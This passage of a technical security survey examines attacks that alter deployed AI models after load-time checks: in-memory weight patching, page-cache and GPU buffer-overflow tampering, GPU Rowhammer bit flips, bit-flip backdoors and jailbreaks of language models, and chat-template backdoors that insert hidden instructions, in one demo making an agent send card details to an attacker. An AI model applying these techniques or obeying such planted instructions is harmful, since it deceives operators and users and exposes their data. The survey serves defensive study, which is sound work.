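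With all three measures in place, an attacker without control of the host could no longer replace the weights through the server's update functions. But the measures don't apply to a program that writes directly into the server's memory, because it doesn't use those functions.

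## Overwriting weights in a running process

A program with enough rights on the host can find a model's weights in the server's memory and write different numbers over them. The file on disk doesn't change, so its hash still matches. Researchers demonstrated this in 2020 and 2021 on small networks, mostly image classifiers. They aimed to plant a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

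### Live Trojan Attacks

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao et al., 2020) assumes an attacker who can run code as an administrator on the victim's machine and who knows the model's architecture and weights. The attacker could learn the architecture and weights by reverse-engineering another copy of the same product, such as the software in a car. The attacker uses a separate computer to calculate new values for a few weights. A program on the victim's machine then finds the old values in memory and overwrites them.

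The patch has to be small because sending a whole replacement model, often tens or hundreds of megabytes, might set off a system that monitors network traffic. Costales and colleagues keep it small with a method they call masked retraining:

1. The attacker copies part of the training data, adds the trigger to the copies, and relabels them with the output the attacker wants.
2. For each weight, the attacker computes the average gradient over the original and altered data together. The gradient measures how much the model's error would change if that weight moved slightly, so weights with large gradients are the most useful ones to change.
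3. In each layer, the attacker selects either the *k* weights with the largest gradients or the block of *k* neighboring weights with the largest total.
4. The attacker retrains the selected weights and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose a layer has five weights with gradients of size 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and *k* is 2. Choosing the largest gradients selects the second and fourth weights. Choosing a block selects the second and third, which are slightly less useful but take only one write to memory. In symbols, the retraining looks for the change Δ that minimizes

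(1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*( *y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ* + *m*Δ) )

where *θ* is the original weights, *L* is the error on example *i*, and the mask *m* is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for any other.

Costales and colleagues call a patch effective if it lowers accuracy on normal inputs by no more than 5 percentage points and more than 90% of triggered inputs produce the attacker's result. For a "highly effective" patch, the limits are 1 point and 95%. They tested patches on a detector of malicious PDF files, a classifier of handwritten digits, a classifier of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and a network that steers a car. The table gives the smallest effective block size among those they tried in every layer.

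| Model | Total weights | Changed per layer | Normal accuracy, before → after | Triggered inputs giving the attacker's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF detector | 107,400 | 10 | 96.5% → 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Digits | 3.3 million | 100 | 99.2% → 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Photographs | 45.9 million | 100 | 95.0% → 92.9% | 97.0% |
| Steering | 2.1 million | 10 | 98.1% → 98.6% | 99.7% |

The steering result is less impressive than it looks because any angle within 30 degrees of the attacker's target counted as correct, and a third of the triggered images already met that standard before the patch.

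An attacker can also change weights in only a few layers. In the photograph classifier, changing 1,000 weights across four layers, or 0.002% of the model, produced the attacker's result on 92.8% of triggered images. The attacker needs little training data. With 1% of the training set and 1,000 changed weights per layer, the patches were effective on three of the four models and fell just short on the PDF detector, at 89.4%.

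Costales and colleagues also wrote sample programs that patch TensorFlow models in memory on Windows and Linux. These programs write to a process's ordinary memory, so an attacker would have to adapt both the search for the weights and the patch to target a split or quantized copy of the model in GPU memory.

### Subnet replacement

*Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who knows only a model's architecture can still plant a backdoor. If many victims run VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the attacker can prepare one patch for all of them, even if each victim trained a separate copy.

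Each layer of such a network has many channels working in parallel. The attacker trains a very narrow network, often a single channel wide, to do nothing except recognize the trigger. Its output *s* should be close to 0 on an ordinary input *x* and close to a large number *a* on the same input with the trigger, written *x*′. Training therefore minimizes the average of

*s*(*x*)² + *λ* ( *s*(*x*′) − *a* )²

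where *λ* sets the relative importance of the two goals. The attacker's program writes this narrow network over one chain of channels in the victim's model. It sets the connections to the neighboring channels to zero, so that they can't interfere, and connects the output to the score of the class the attacker wants. If *a* is 20, the trigger adds 20 to that score. Under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, this multiplies the odds of that class by about 485 million.

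The attack overwrites one narrow chain of neurons in the victim's model, less than 0.05% of VGG-16. Qi and colleagues simulated it on ten separately trained copies of the model. On average, the share of images with the trigger that were classified as the attacker's chosen class rose from 0.8% to 96.0%, while accuracy on normal images fell by 0.31 percentage points.

*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie et al., 2021), a fuller version of the work, tested more architectures. The median success rate was above 99% on all of them, but the damage to normal accuracy depended on the network's width. On CIFAR-10, the median loss was 0.24 points for VGG-16 and 9.4 points for MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the losses were 1.3 and 13.6 points. An operator who retested MobileNet-V2 would probably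 notice the drop.

Qi and colleagues carried out the attack on a real machine, a server in their laboratory. In one version, a library they had planted took control of the loading process and inserted the narrow network as the weights entered memory. In the other, they injected code into a process that had already loaded its model, and the code found and replaced the weights. They report that both versions worked, but they give accuracy figures only for the simulations. In the later paper, they carried out the loading version on Windows and Linux without modifying the weight file.

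An attack that changes the weights during loading can defeat a check by a separate program, such as the preliminary container that Sigstore's add-on runs. That program reads the clean file and approves it, but the server then receives different weights. A server that hashed the bytes it received might detect the change, unless the attacker had also tampered with the hashing code.

### Altered weights in the file cache

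An attacker can also change a model without writing to the server's own memory. A program can load a model by copying the file into private memory or by mapping it, which means using the operating system's cached copy directly. Mapping avoids a second full-size copy of the weights, as *MemVanta* (2026) explains. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, maps the file by default. *I Know What You Said* (2025) found that turning mapping off reduced loading performance by 17% and that running two or more copies of the program then took nearly 32% more memory.

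Linux writes a cached page back to disk only if it has marked the page as changed. If a flaw lets someone alter the page without setting that mark, the disk copy stays unchanged while programs that read the file get the altered version. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li et al., 2026) describes attacks that use the cache this way. The attacker gets the weights into the cache and corrupts them there, and the victim later loads the corrupted copy. A server that maps the file would be affected immediately, but one that has already copied its weights to a GPU would be affected only when it next loads them.

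In April 2026, researchers disclosed a Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail, that allowed this kind of change without administrator rights. According to CERT/CC, an ordinary local user could write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any file the user could read. Four bytes hold two weights at the usual 16-bit precision. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* notes that a standard disk examination would not detect the change. Containers on the same machine share the cache, so the attack can cross between them, according to Security Affairs' *Copy Fail*. These accounts describe attackers using the flaw to gain full control of the machine and don't mention AI models, but a weight file is as exposed as any other readable file. Linux developers had committed a fix four weeks before the disclosure, so only machines that haven't been updated remain at risk.

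A hash check will detect the change only if it runs afterward and reads through the cache rather than directly from the disk. Tinfoil's dm-verity checks blocks when the kernel reads them from disk, so it would not detect a change to a page already in the cache.

A developer posting on the forum Hacker News as piotrbednarsalt described a cruder attack on a language model running in llama.cpp. Another process edited the mapped model file, and the server used the new weights from the next token, without a restart. An attacker could then make the model answer "Pwned" to any prompt. This edit changes the file on disk, so rehashing it would reveal the attack.

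### Memory errors on the GPU

A buffer overflow happens when a program copies more data into a region of memory than it can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. *Hacking Neural Networks* (2019) pointed out that a GPU may hold an input image and the model's weights in the same memory, so an oversized image could overwrite the weights. The paper included this attack as an exercise for readers.

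*GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) demonstrates an attack on a cloud-style server with an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The attacker is a remote user who can only send requests but knows how the model's weights are laid out in memory. An oversized request overflows a buffer while the server is preparing the input, and the GPU then runs instructions chosen by the attacker. Those instructions overwrite the weights, so later users get answers from the damaged model.

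Setting 10% of the first-layer weights to large values reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 87.4% to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 0.09%. When the attacker could choose which weights to overwrite but not their new values, the same amount of tampering barely affected either model.

Guo and colleagues also attacked three small language models from the Flan-T5 family. When they could choose the values they wrote, they reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test to the level of guessing. Without that control, even the heaviest tampering only lowered the largest model's accuracy from 42% to 35%. They did not plant backdoors in these models, but an attacker who can write any value could presumably do so with a patch prepared in advance.

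The main weakness of this evidence is that Guo and colleagues planted the overflow themselves. They had found no exploitable flaw in the major frameworks, but thought some probably existed and cited a survey of 175 GPU programs that found 13 overflows. Their experiment shows what a remote client could do with such a flaw, but not how often real servers have one. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) searches for real memory errors in deep-learning frameworks.

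### How small a patch would a language model need?

Recent work on backdoors in model files suggests the patch could be very small. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited neurons that normally have almost no effect on a model's output. Each edited neuron makes the model write one token of a harmful command when the trigger appears. In an 8-billion-parameter model built to operate a computer terminal, seven edited neurons produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and never in the normal ones. In a 27-billion-parameter model, six edited neurons produced it in 83.7% of triggered tests.

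Designing a patch also takes less expertise than it did in 2020. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five general-purpose language models a network's weights and a description of the desired backdoor. The editing models couldn't run the network, compute gradients or see example data. All five succeeded on a small digit classifier, in one case by changing six weights. Only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on the other two targets, an image classifier and a half-billion-parameter language model that sorted news articles. In one version of the news model, it changed 0.02% of the weights. The news model then labeled every article with the trigger "Sports", while its accuracy on articles without the trigger fell by only 0.3 points.

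Both papers assume that the attacker edits the model before deployment, so a load-time check against the original publisher's hash would detect the change. The same edits should work in memory, since the model computes with whatever values are stored there, but neither paper tested this on a live server.

In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used physical access to a device to change a language model in its memory. They placed a coil over the chip of a small computer of the kind used in robots and fired an electromagnetic pulse as the model loaded. A single pulse could wipe out a chosen layer and reduce the model's refusals of harmful requests by about half or more. The file on disk was unchanged, and the damage lasted until the model was next reloaded. An attacker would need to remove the device's heatsink or casing, so the attack threatens robots and other equipment in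 the field more than it threatens data centers.

### Couldn't an administrator do worse anyway?

Part of the case for simply guarding the host is that an administrator may have easier ways to do harm than changing weights. Costales and colleagues accept that their attacker has administrator rights, but reply that a weight patch is harder to discover and understand than the alternatives.

An attacker who uses a malicious program to rewrite a model's answers has to leave that program running, and an investigator who finds it can eventually work out what it does. Patching the weights requires running foreign code only once, after which the operator's own software produces the harmful output. An intruder who had access for ten minutes could use the backdoor for weeks by sending ordinary requests that contain the trigger, though the initial break-in may still leave traces.

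The patch also disappears when the server restarts, along with the best evidence of it. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) takes the approach of examining a saved image of the machine's memory, but someone has to save the image before the restart. If the server reloads verified weights every night, the attacker has to break in again every day. A load-time check therefore limits how long an in-memory patch lasts, even though it can't detect one.

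AI agents working with Zeng and colleagues built a detector that flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones, without needing a clean copy for comparison. This weakens Costales and colleagues' 2020 claim that nobody may be able to tell what a patch does. But if 10 models out of 1,000 had been edited, the detector would find about 9 of them and raise about 96 false alarms. Its success rate also applies to only one style of edit, and Costales and colleagues showed that an attacker can train a patch to evade a particular runtime detector. An operator who has the original weights doesn't need to interpret a patch, because any unexplained difference between the weights in memory and the approved ones is enough to show that something is wrong.

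The objection is right that a weight patch gives an administrator no new power, but the patch is a quieter way to use that power. The objection doesn't apply to attackers who start without administrator rights, such as the remote client in Guo and colleagues' experiment or a local user exploiting Copy Fail. They could change a few weights without ever taking over the host. Another tenant may not need a software flaw, because repeated memory accesses can disturb the chips that store the weights, an effect called Rowhammer.

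## Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer lets a program change data it has no permission to write. The program only reads its own memory, but it reads so fast that it disturbs adjacent memory cells. Access controls don't stop this, because the program never writes to a forbidden address. If the adjacent cells hold another customer's model, the attack can change its weights after the load-time check, and the attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's server.

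### How reading one row changes another

DRAM, the working memory of computers and GPUs, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Reading any bit requires opening its whole row, which makes nearby rows leak slightly faster. If a row is opened enough times between two refreshes, bits in nearby rows can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

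*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card by repeatedly opening nearby rows. The card was the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. It refreshes each row every 23 milliseconds, and the most vulnerable bits flipped after a nearby row was opened about 12,300 times in that period. The memory chips defend against this by tracking the most frequently opened rows and refreshing their neighbors early. On the A6000, this defense can track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip), so Lin and colleagues got past it by opening 17 or more.

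The harm depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point weight has one sign bit, five exponent bits *e* and ten fraction bits *f*, and its value is

± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f* / 1024)

For a weight of 0.5, *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary, and *f* is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit gives about 0.5005, which would hardly change the model's output. Most weights are smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 65,536, which makes it dominate its layer's output.

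### GPUHammer: eight flips

Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of the A6000 for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that flipped. They had switched off the card's error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair small errors.

Lin and colleagues then attacked five image classifiers, with attacker and victim taking turns on the same GPU. The attacker finds a cell it can flip in its own memory and frees that piece of memory at the right moment. A common memory manager then assigns the piece to the next program that requests memory, in this case the victim, which stores its weights there. They tried 50 positions for each model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result.

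Two of the tested flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one reduced all five models to about 0.1% accuracy, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 had started at 80.3%. It took eight attempts on average to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy. Two other flips hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the eight flips could hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models in that format were not seriously damaged.

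This attacker can break a model but has little control over how it breaks, and an operator would soon notice a classifier that was always wrong.

### GPUBreach: access to all of the GPU's memory

The next attack targeted a page table instead of the weights, which gave the intruder much more control. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations, so it determines which memory the program can reach. NVIDIA's driver keeps the GPU's page tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can alter them.

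*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage attack. The attacker's program first gets part of its own page table placed on a memory cell it can flip. It then flips a bit there so that one entry points to a different location. Finally, it gets another part of its page table placed at that location. The program can then edit its own page table, and so read or write any address in the GPU's memory.

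The demonstration used an A6000, again with ECC off. The program stole cryptographic keys and a language model's weights, and it altered the code of a math library so that models gave wrong answers. It also gained root access to the host, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

Lin and colleagues don't report planting a backdoor in a model's weights. But a program that can write any value to any GPU address could presumably install a patch like the one Costales and colleagues prepared in 2020, once it had found the weights. An attacker with this access no longer depends on where the flippable cells are.

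The attack also works when nobody else is renting the GPU, because a low-privileged program on the victim's own machine can carry it out. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used page tables in a similar way but needed the IOMMU switched off.

### GPUThor: getting past error correction

Until August 2026, turning on ECC was a simple defense against all of these attacks. The A6000 can store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data (eight 16-bit weights), which lets it repair one wrong bit and detect two. The earlier attacks produced so few flips that two almost never fell in the same 16 bytes.

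With ECC off, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. They stopped the GPU from merging repeated reads of the same row, a behavior that had weakened earlier attacks. They also found that the memory's built-in defense acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, so an attack can concentrate on its main row for longer. Together, these changes let them open that row 6.6 times as often.

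At that rate, flips start to land close together. In four banks on each card, Lin and colleagues found 387 pairs of flips within the same 16 bytes, and two triples. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the pairs and both triples. These counts come from cards with ECC off, so they indicate what ECC would have to handle.

ECC handles two and three flips differently:

- With *two* flips, the hardware detects an error it can't repair. It stops every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset.
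- With *three*, the hardware can mistake the pattern for a single error. It "repairs" a fourth bit that was correct, and carries on with four wrong bits.

Lin and colleagues could directly test the effect of ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn it on. In four banks of the A6000's memory, they caused 94 errors that the card couldn't repair and one silent error, which led to root access on the host even with the IOMMU on.

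An attacker can also use the detected errors, because the GPU takes up to 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting one, and a program can still use the corrupted page table during that time. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable places. Lin and colleagues also gained root this way, but only with the IOMMU off. Finding the right bits without crashing the card took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes after that.

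A single silent error is weak evidence of how often the more dangerous route would work. But the four banks are only about 1% of the A6000's memory, so an attacker who searched longer would probably find more. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported root access with ECC on for all four cards, which is more than the experiment showed.

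| Attack | Card | ECC | Flips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | Off | 16 per GB | Image classifiers reduced to guessing |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | Off | 45 per GB | Access to all GPU memory, then root on the host |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off | 72,000–377,000 per GB | Same type of page-table attack in about a minute |
| GPUThor | A6000 | On | 94 detected errors and 1 silent error in four banks | Root on the host after days of preparation |

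GPUThor can also keep a GPU out of service. On the A6000 with ECC enabled, it caused roughly one crash an hour. Within 18 hours, a memory bank had run out of spare rows to replace faulty ones, and the card flagged itself as defective.

### What NVIDIA advised

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA told customers to make sure ECC was on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists the products covered, including workstation and data-center cards from several generations. NVIDIA added that the risk depended on the memory device, the platform and the settings, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD's *GPUHammer* notice also pointed to ECC for its cards with GDDR6.

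Turning on ECC was good advice at the time, but not everyone followed it. In tests by Lin and colleagues, ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. While preparing GPUBreach, the same group found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

NVIDIA published new guidance on August 21, 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. OSG (2026), an organization that pools computing capacity for researchers, summarized it for the sites in its network. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now together with the IOMMU, and says that ECC alone is not a complete defense. It also advises customers to

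- use data-center products where they need more assurance,
- watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and
- review how they share GPUs between users.

A driver update doesn't fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

An IOMMU restricts only the GPU's access to the host's memory, so it doesn't protect weights in the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is true of the attack that uses detected errors, but GPUBreach gained root with the IOMMU on, and so did GPUThor after its one silent error.

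Monitoring also has gaps. Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a silent error doesn't trigger replacement of the faulty row. A sudden rise in corrected errors is still a good reason to investigate, because the attacker usually causes many single flips while looking for a useful group of flips.

### Do these attacks reach data-center GPUs?

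The 140 GB model, split into four 35 GB shares, would fit on four A6000s, but a large provider would more likely use data-center cards such as the A100 or H100, which have HBM, a different type of memory. By August 2026, the Toronto group had not flipped a bit in any GPU's HBM. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA also says that the researchers' patterns caused no flips on the HBM2e devices tested.

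Memory type alone doesn't explain the results, because GPUThor also failed on several other cards with GDDR6, including the newer L4 and L40, and the A10, which is from the same generation as the A6000. Those cards may have different built-in defenses, or their chips may be less vulnerable.

HBM is probably not immune to bit flips. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after a row was opened about 20,000 times. Those tests used special equipment that controlled the memory directly, whereas an attacker on a GPU would also have to get past the GPU's defenses. Newer HBM has error correction inside the chip, which could be hiding single flips from researchers. The A100 and later cards also still rely on ECC that three flips can defeat, so GPUThor's method could work on them if someone found a way to cause enough flips. The absence of flips on these cards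 so far is only limited evidence that they are safe, because researchers have made few attempts.

### How few flips would an attacker need?

In theory, an attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs to flip very few. An early method for planting a backdoor in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, needed 84 flips, and a later one needed 12. OneFlip, published in 2025, needs only one in the entire model, according to *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

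Language models are vulnerable too, despite their size. PrisonBreak can make one comply with harmful requests after fewer than 25 flips, and another attack, SBFA, can ruin the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B with just one, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) report in *TFL*. Their own attack, TFL, makes a model give chosen false answers to chosen questions. It selects the bits one at a time:

1. Measure how strongly each weight affects the probability of the false answer, using the gradient.
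2. Multiply the gradient by the largest change that a single flip could make to that weight, and keep the 100 bits with the highest scores. The search excludes flips that would push a weight outside the normal range for its layer, because a huge value could crash the model.
3. Try each of the 100. Choose the one that does most to promote the false answer with the least harm on unrelated text or test questions.
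4. Flip that bit and start again, up to a limit of 50.

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.2 and a flip could change it by 0.5, while another has a gradient of 0.9 and a flip could change it by only 0.01. The first scores 0.1 and the second 0.009, so the method ranks the first higher even though the model is less sensitive to it.

Guo and colleagues flipped three or four bits to make Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B took seven flips, and Llama-3.1-8B took 13 or 14. These false answers were plausible because they named a real president and a real mountain. The researchers needed 32 flips to make Qwen3-8B give the less plausible answers "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon".

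TFL is easier to notice than one would expect from these small numbers. After the attack with plausible answers, the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B scored 48% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 68% after PrisonBreak, so TFL seems to have damaged a lot of its general knowledge. After the attack with made-up names, a 16-bit version scored 32%. An operator who regularly tested the running model might notice either drop.

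These methods also assume that the attacker can flip the bits they select, which is the hard part. Even on the A5000, the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, only about one bit in 23,000 flipped. GPUHammer's rate on the A6000 was about one in 540 million. An attacker who needs one particular bit has to get the model moved in memory until that bit lands on a flippable cell. An attacker who only wants to sabotage the model can use the top exponent bit of almost any weight, which is why GPUHammer succeeded with so few flips.

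Guo and colleagues used Rowhammer on DDR3 and DDR4, the memory of ordinary computers, not on a GPU. According to the GPUBreach paper, however, earlier work had used GPU Rowhammer to jailbreak a language model.

### Unplanned flips

An attacker who hammers a row to flip one bit often flips others nearby. Roy and colleagues tested how these extra flips affect a backdoor, using three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers. The share of memory pages (4 KB blocks) containing bits that would flip ranged from 7% to 61% across the modules.

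In tests on ResNet-20, which normally classifies 90% of ordinary images correctly, OneFlip worked well on the least vulnerable memory module. On the most vulnerable module, unplanned bit flips reduced normal accuracy to 64%, and only 67% of images with the trigger produced the attacker's result. The accuracy of the larger VGG-16 fell from 93% to between 53% and 75%, depending on the module. Although the backdoor needs only one flip in theory, unplanned flips on real hardware can severely damage the model's accuracy.

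ROBBIN, their own attack, uses all the flips that the hardware will produce:

1. The attacker maps which bits flip on the victim's memory module. Sustained hammering, over about 500 refresh cycles, makes the same bits flip each time.
2. For each page of weights, the attacker scores the available memory pages by how much their flips would help the backdoor.
3. The attacker simulates the 20 best placements with every expected flip included, and keeps the one that helps most without reducing normal accuracy too far.
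4. The attacker repeats this for other pages of weights until the backdoor is strong enough, then arranges the model in memory accordingly and hammers the chosen pages.

With this method, about 90% of images with the trigger produced the attacker's result on all three modules, while normal accuracy stayed above 83%. The attack hammered between 18 and 130 pages. It also worked on ResNet-50, a deeper classifier with 1,000 classes, where normal accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%.

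The flips account for only part of the 90% figure. The trigger was a specially designed patch covering a tenth of the image, and in one comparison the patch alone fooled an unaltered ResNet-20 on 49% of images. The flips raised the success rate to 90%. The five-point loss in normal accuracy is also large enough for a routine test to detect. Roy and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on language models.

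Their results suggest that GPU attackers face a trade-off between choice of target and collateral damage. GPUHammer found only one flip in each affected row, so an attacker using it would cause few unplanned flips but have few cells to choose from. GPUThor averaged 0.76 flips per row across all rows of an A5000, and each row holds 1,024 16-bit weights. An attacker using it has far more choice but would also cause more collateral damage. The page-table route avoids most of this problem because, once it succeeds, the attacker can write exact values.

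Roy and colleagues also suggest defending against the attack by mapping the vulnerable pages in advance and never storing weights there. This reduced the attack's success rate to what the patch achieved alone. But on the most vulnerable module, it would make 61% of the memory unavailable for weights, so they propose excluding only the worst pages.

### Can someone change the weights without controlling the host?

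The first of the three claims behind load-time checking was that nobody can change the weights after loading without controlling the host. GPUHammer is a counterexample, because its attacker changes another customer's weights by running an ordinary program on a shared GPU, without controlling the host. That attacker couldn't disable a second check, so a checksum of the weights in GPU memory, such as the one RADAR uses, could reveal the change.

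GPUBreach can reach the weights before it controls the host, but it can then take over the host and interfere with any check that runs there. With ECC on, GPUThor also gains control of the host. In both cases, as in the Triton chain, the attacker starts without that control, although a defender could argue that the claim still holds because the attacker ends up with it.

The GPU demonstrations cover only four workstation cards from one generation, so they don't show that these attacks work on every server. The attacker must also be able to run code on the card, which a remote client who can only send prompts to a model cannot do. An operator who uses data-center GPUs, gives each customer a whole card, and turns on both ECC and the IOMMU is much safer. Lin and colleagues say that dividing a GPU's memory between customers with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature prevents the GPUHammer attack,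 because customers then don't share a memory bank.

Not sharing the GPU doesn't entirely remove the risk. As The Next Web points out, many AI systems run code their operators didn't write, including downloaded packages and programs written by AI agents. If that code can use a vulnerable card, it has the access that GPUBreach and GPUThor require.

Load-time checking can still be reasonable on suitable hardware, but "securing the host" then has to include choosing the memory and controlling who runs code on the GPU. These precautions don't protect the chat template or the tokenizer.

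## Changing what the model reads

A model's answer depends on the text or image it receives as well as on its weights, and the server prepares that input with its own programs and files. Someone who alters those programs or files can change the answers without changing the weights. This contradicts the second claim behind load-time checking, that unchanged weights mean unchanged behavior.

### A backdoor in the chat template

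The chat template usually puts the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, at the beginning of the model's input. Models are trained to prioritize these instructions over the user's. A template that inserts extra text there can therefore give the model instructions that neither the operator nor the user wrote.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, planted a backdoor this way. Fogel and Cohen also worked on BadEngram, which retrained a few weights, but here they left all the weights alone. Let *m* be a conversation, *T*(*m*) the text that the original template produces, *τ* a trigger phrase and *π* a hidden instruction. The altered template *T*′ produces

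*T*′(*m*) = *π* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains *τ*

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

The hidden instruction comes before the operator's system prompt. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a program that may have hundreds, and it uses only ordinary features of the template language, such as "if" statements.

In one test, the trigger was "please answer precisely", a phrase a user might add to get a more careful answer. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. When asked who wrote *1984*, Llama-3.1-8B normally output George Orwell, but it output Aldous Huxley when the question included the trigger.

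Without the trigger phrase, the two templates produce exactly the same text, so the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Most weight edits lower it at least slightly. An operator could run thousands of test questions and see no difference if none of them contained the phrase.

### Effects on answers and agents

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. The trigger or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

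The effect varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B's fell only from 90.0% to 67.6%. Among the Llama and Qwen 2.5 models, the larger ones were easier to mislead. Fogel and colleagues think models that follow instructions more faithfully are more vulnerable, which would make the problem worse as models improve, but they haven't shown that one causes the other.

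In a second test, the hidden instruction told the models to include an attacker's web address in their answers. On average, they included it 90% of the time when told to show it visibly, 81% when told to put it in a hidden comment, and 67% when told to encode it. They never included it without the trigger.

The researchers also ran three of the 18 models on four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. With the trigger, accuracy was between 2% and 10% for every combination of model and engine. The choice of engine made little difference because all four run the template before the model computes anything.

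The backdoor can do more damage when the model controls an agent, a program that acts through tools such as a web browser. In one demonstration, an agent bought two items from a mock shop with a test card. The trigger was the wording of the checkout form, so nobody had to type a special phrase. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three other runs that never reached the checkout.

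A larger test covered 3,868 agent episodes from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent, using the altered template, did what the attacker wanted.

| Model | AgentDojo, no trigger | AgentDojo, trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | Under 1% | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
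| GPT-OSS-20B | Under 1% | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Under 1% | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

Qwen3-8B rarely refused, so its lower figures don't mean that it recognized the attack. In 46% of its failed AgentDojo episodes, it reasoned about the user's task and overlooked the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it reached its token limit before acting.

Both benchmarks include defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. These defenses mostly failed, because the template places the attacker's instruction among the operator's own. One defense cut Mistral-8B's attack success rate on Agent Security Bench from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

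*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design. Its template adds the same instruction to every conversation, and the model has to detect the trigger. The paper tested six open models and three commercial ones on five classification tasks. With a trigger word, Llama-3.1-70B put nearly 100% of news articles in the attacker's chosen category, where chance would give 25%. For product reviews, the rate was only 36%, compared with 17% by chance.

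This design is also easier to notice because the instruction is always present. In one case, a model's accuracy on ordinary spam detection fell from 77% to 52%. Outsiders can't edit the templates of commercial models, so Wang and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt instead, which makes those results less direct evidence.

### Which checks would detect the change?

Fogel and colleagues distributed their altered templates in GGUF files, which hold the template, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the weights together. A hash of the weights alone doesn't detect these changes, just as it didn't detect the template edited at 08:00 in the earlier example. A hash of the whole file, or of the template alone, reveals the change only if the operator has a trusted value to compare it with. If the operator copies the expected hash from the page that offers the poisoned file, the file will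 match it. A hash from the model's original producer may not exist, because other people make most GGUF copies. The template is easier to compare with the original, since someone who quantizes a model often has no reason to change it. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their SHA-256 hashes and displays any lines that differ.

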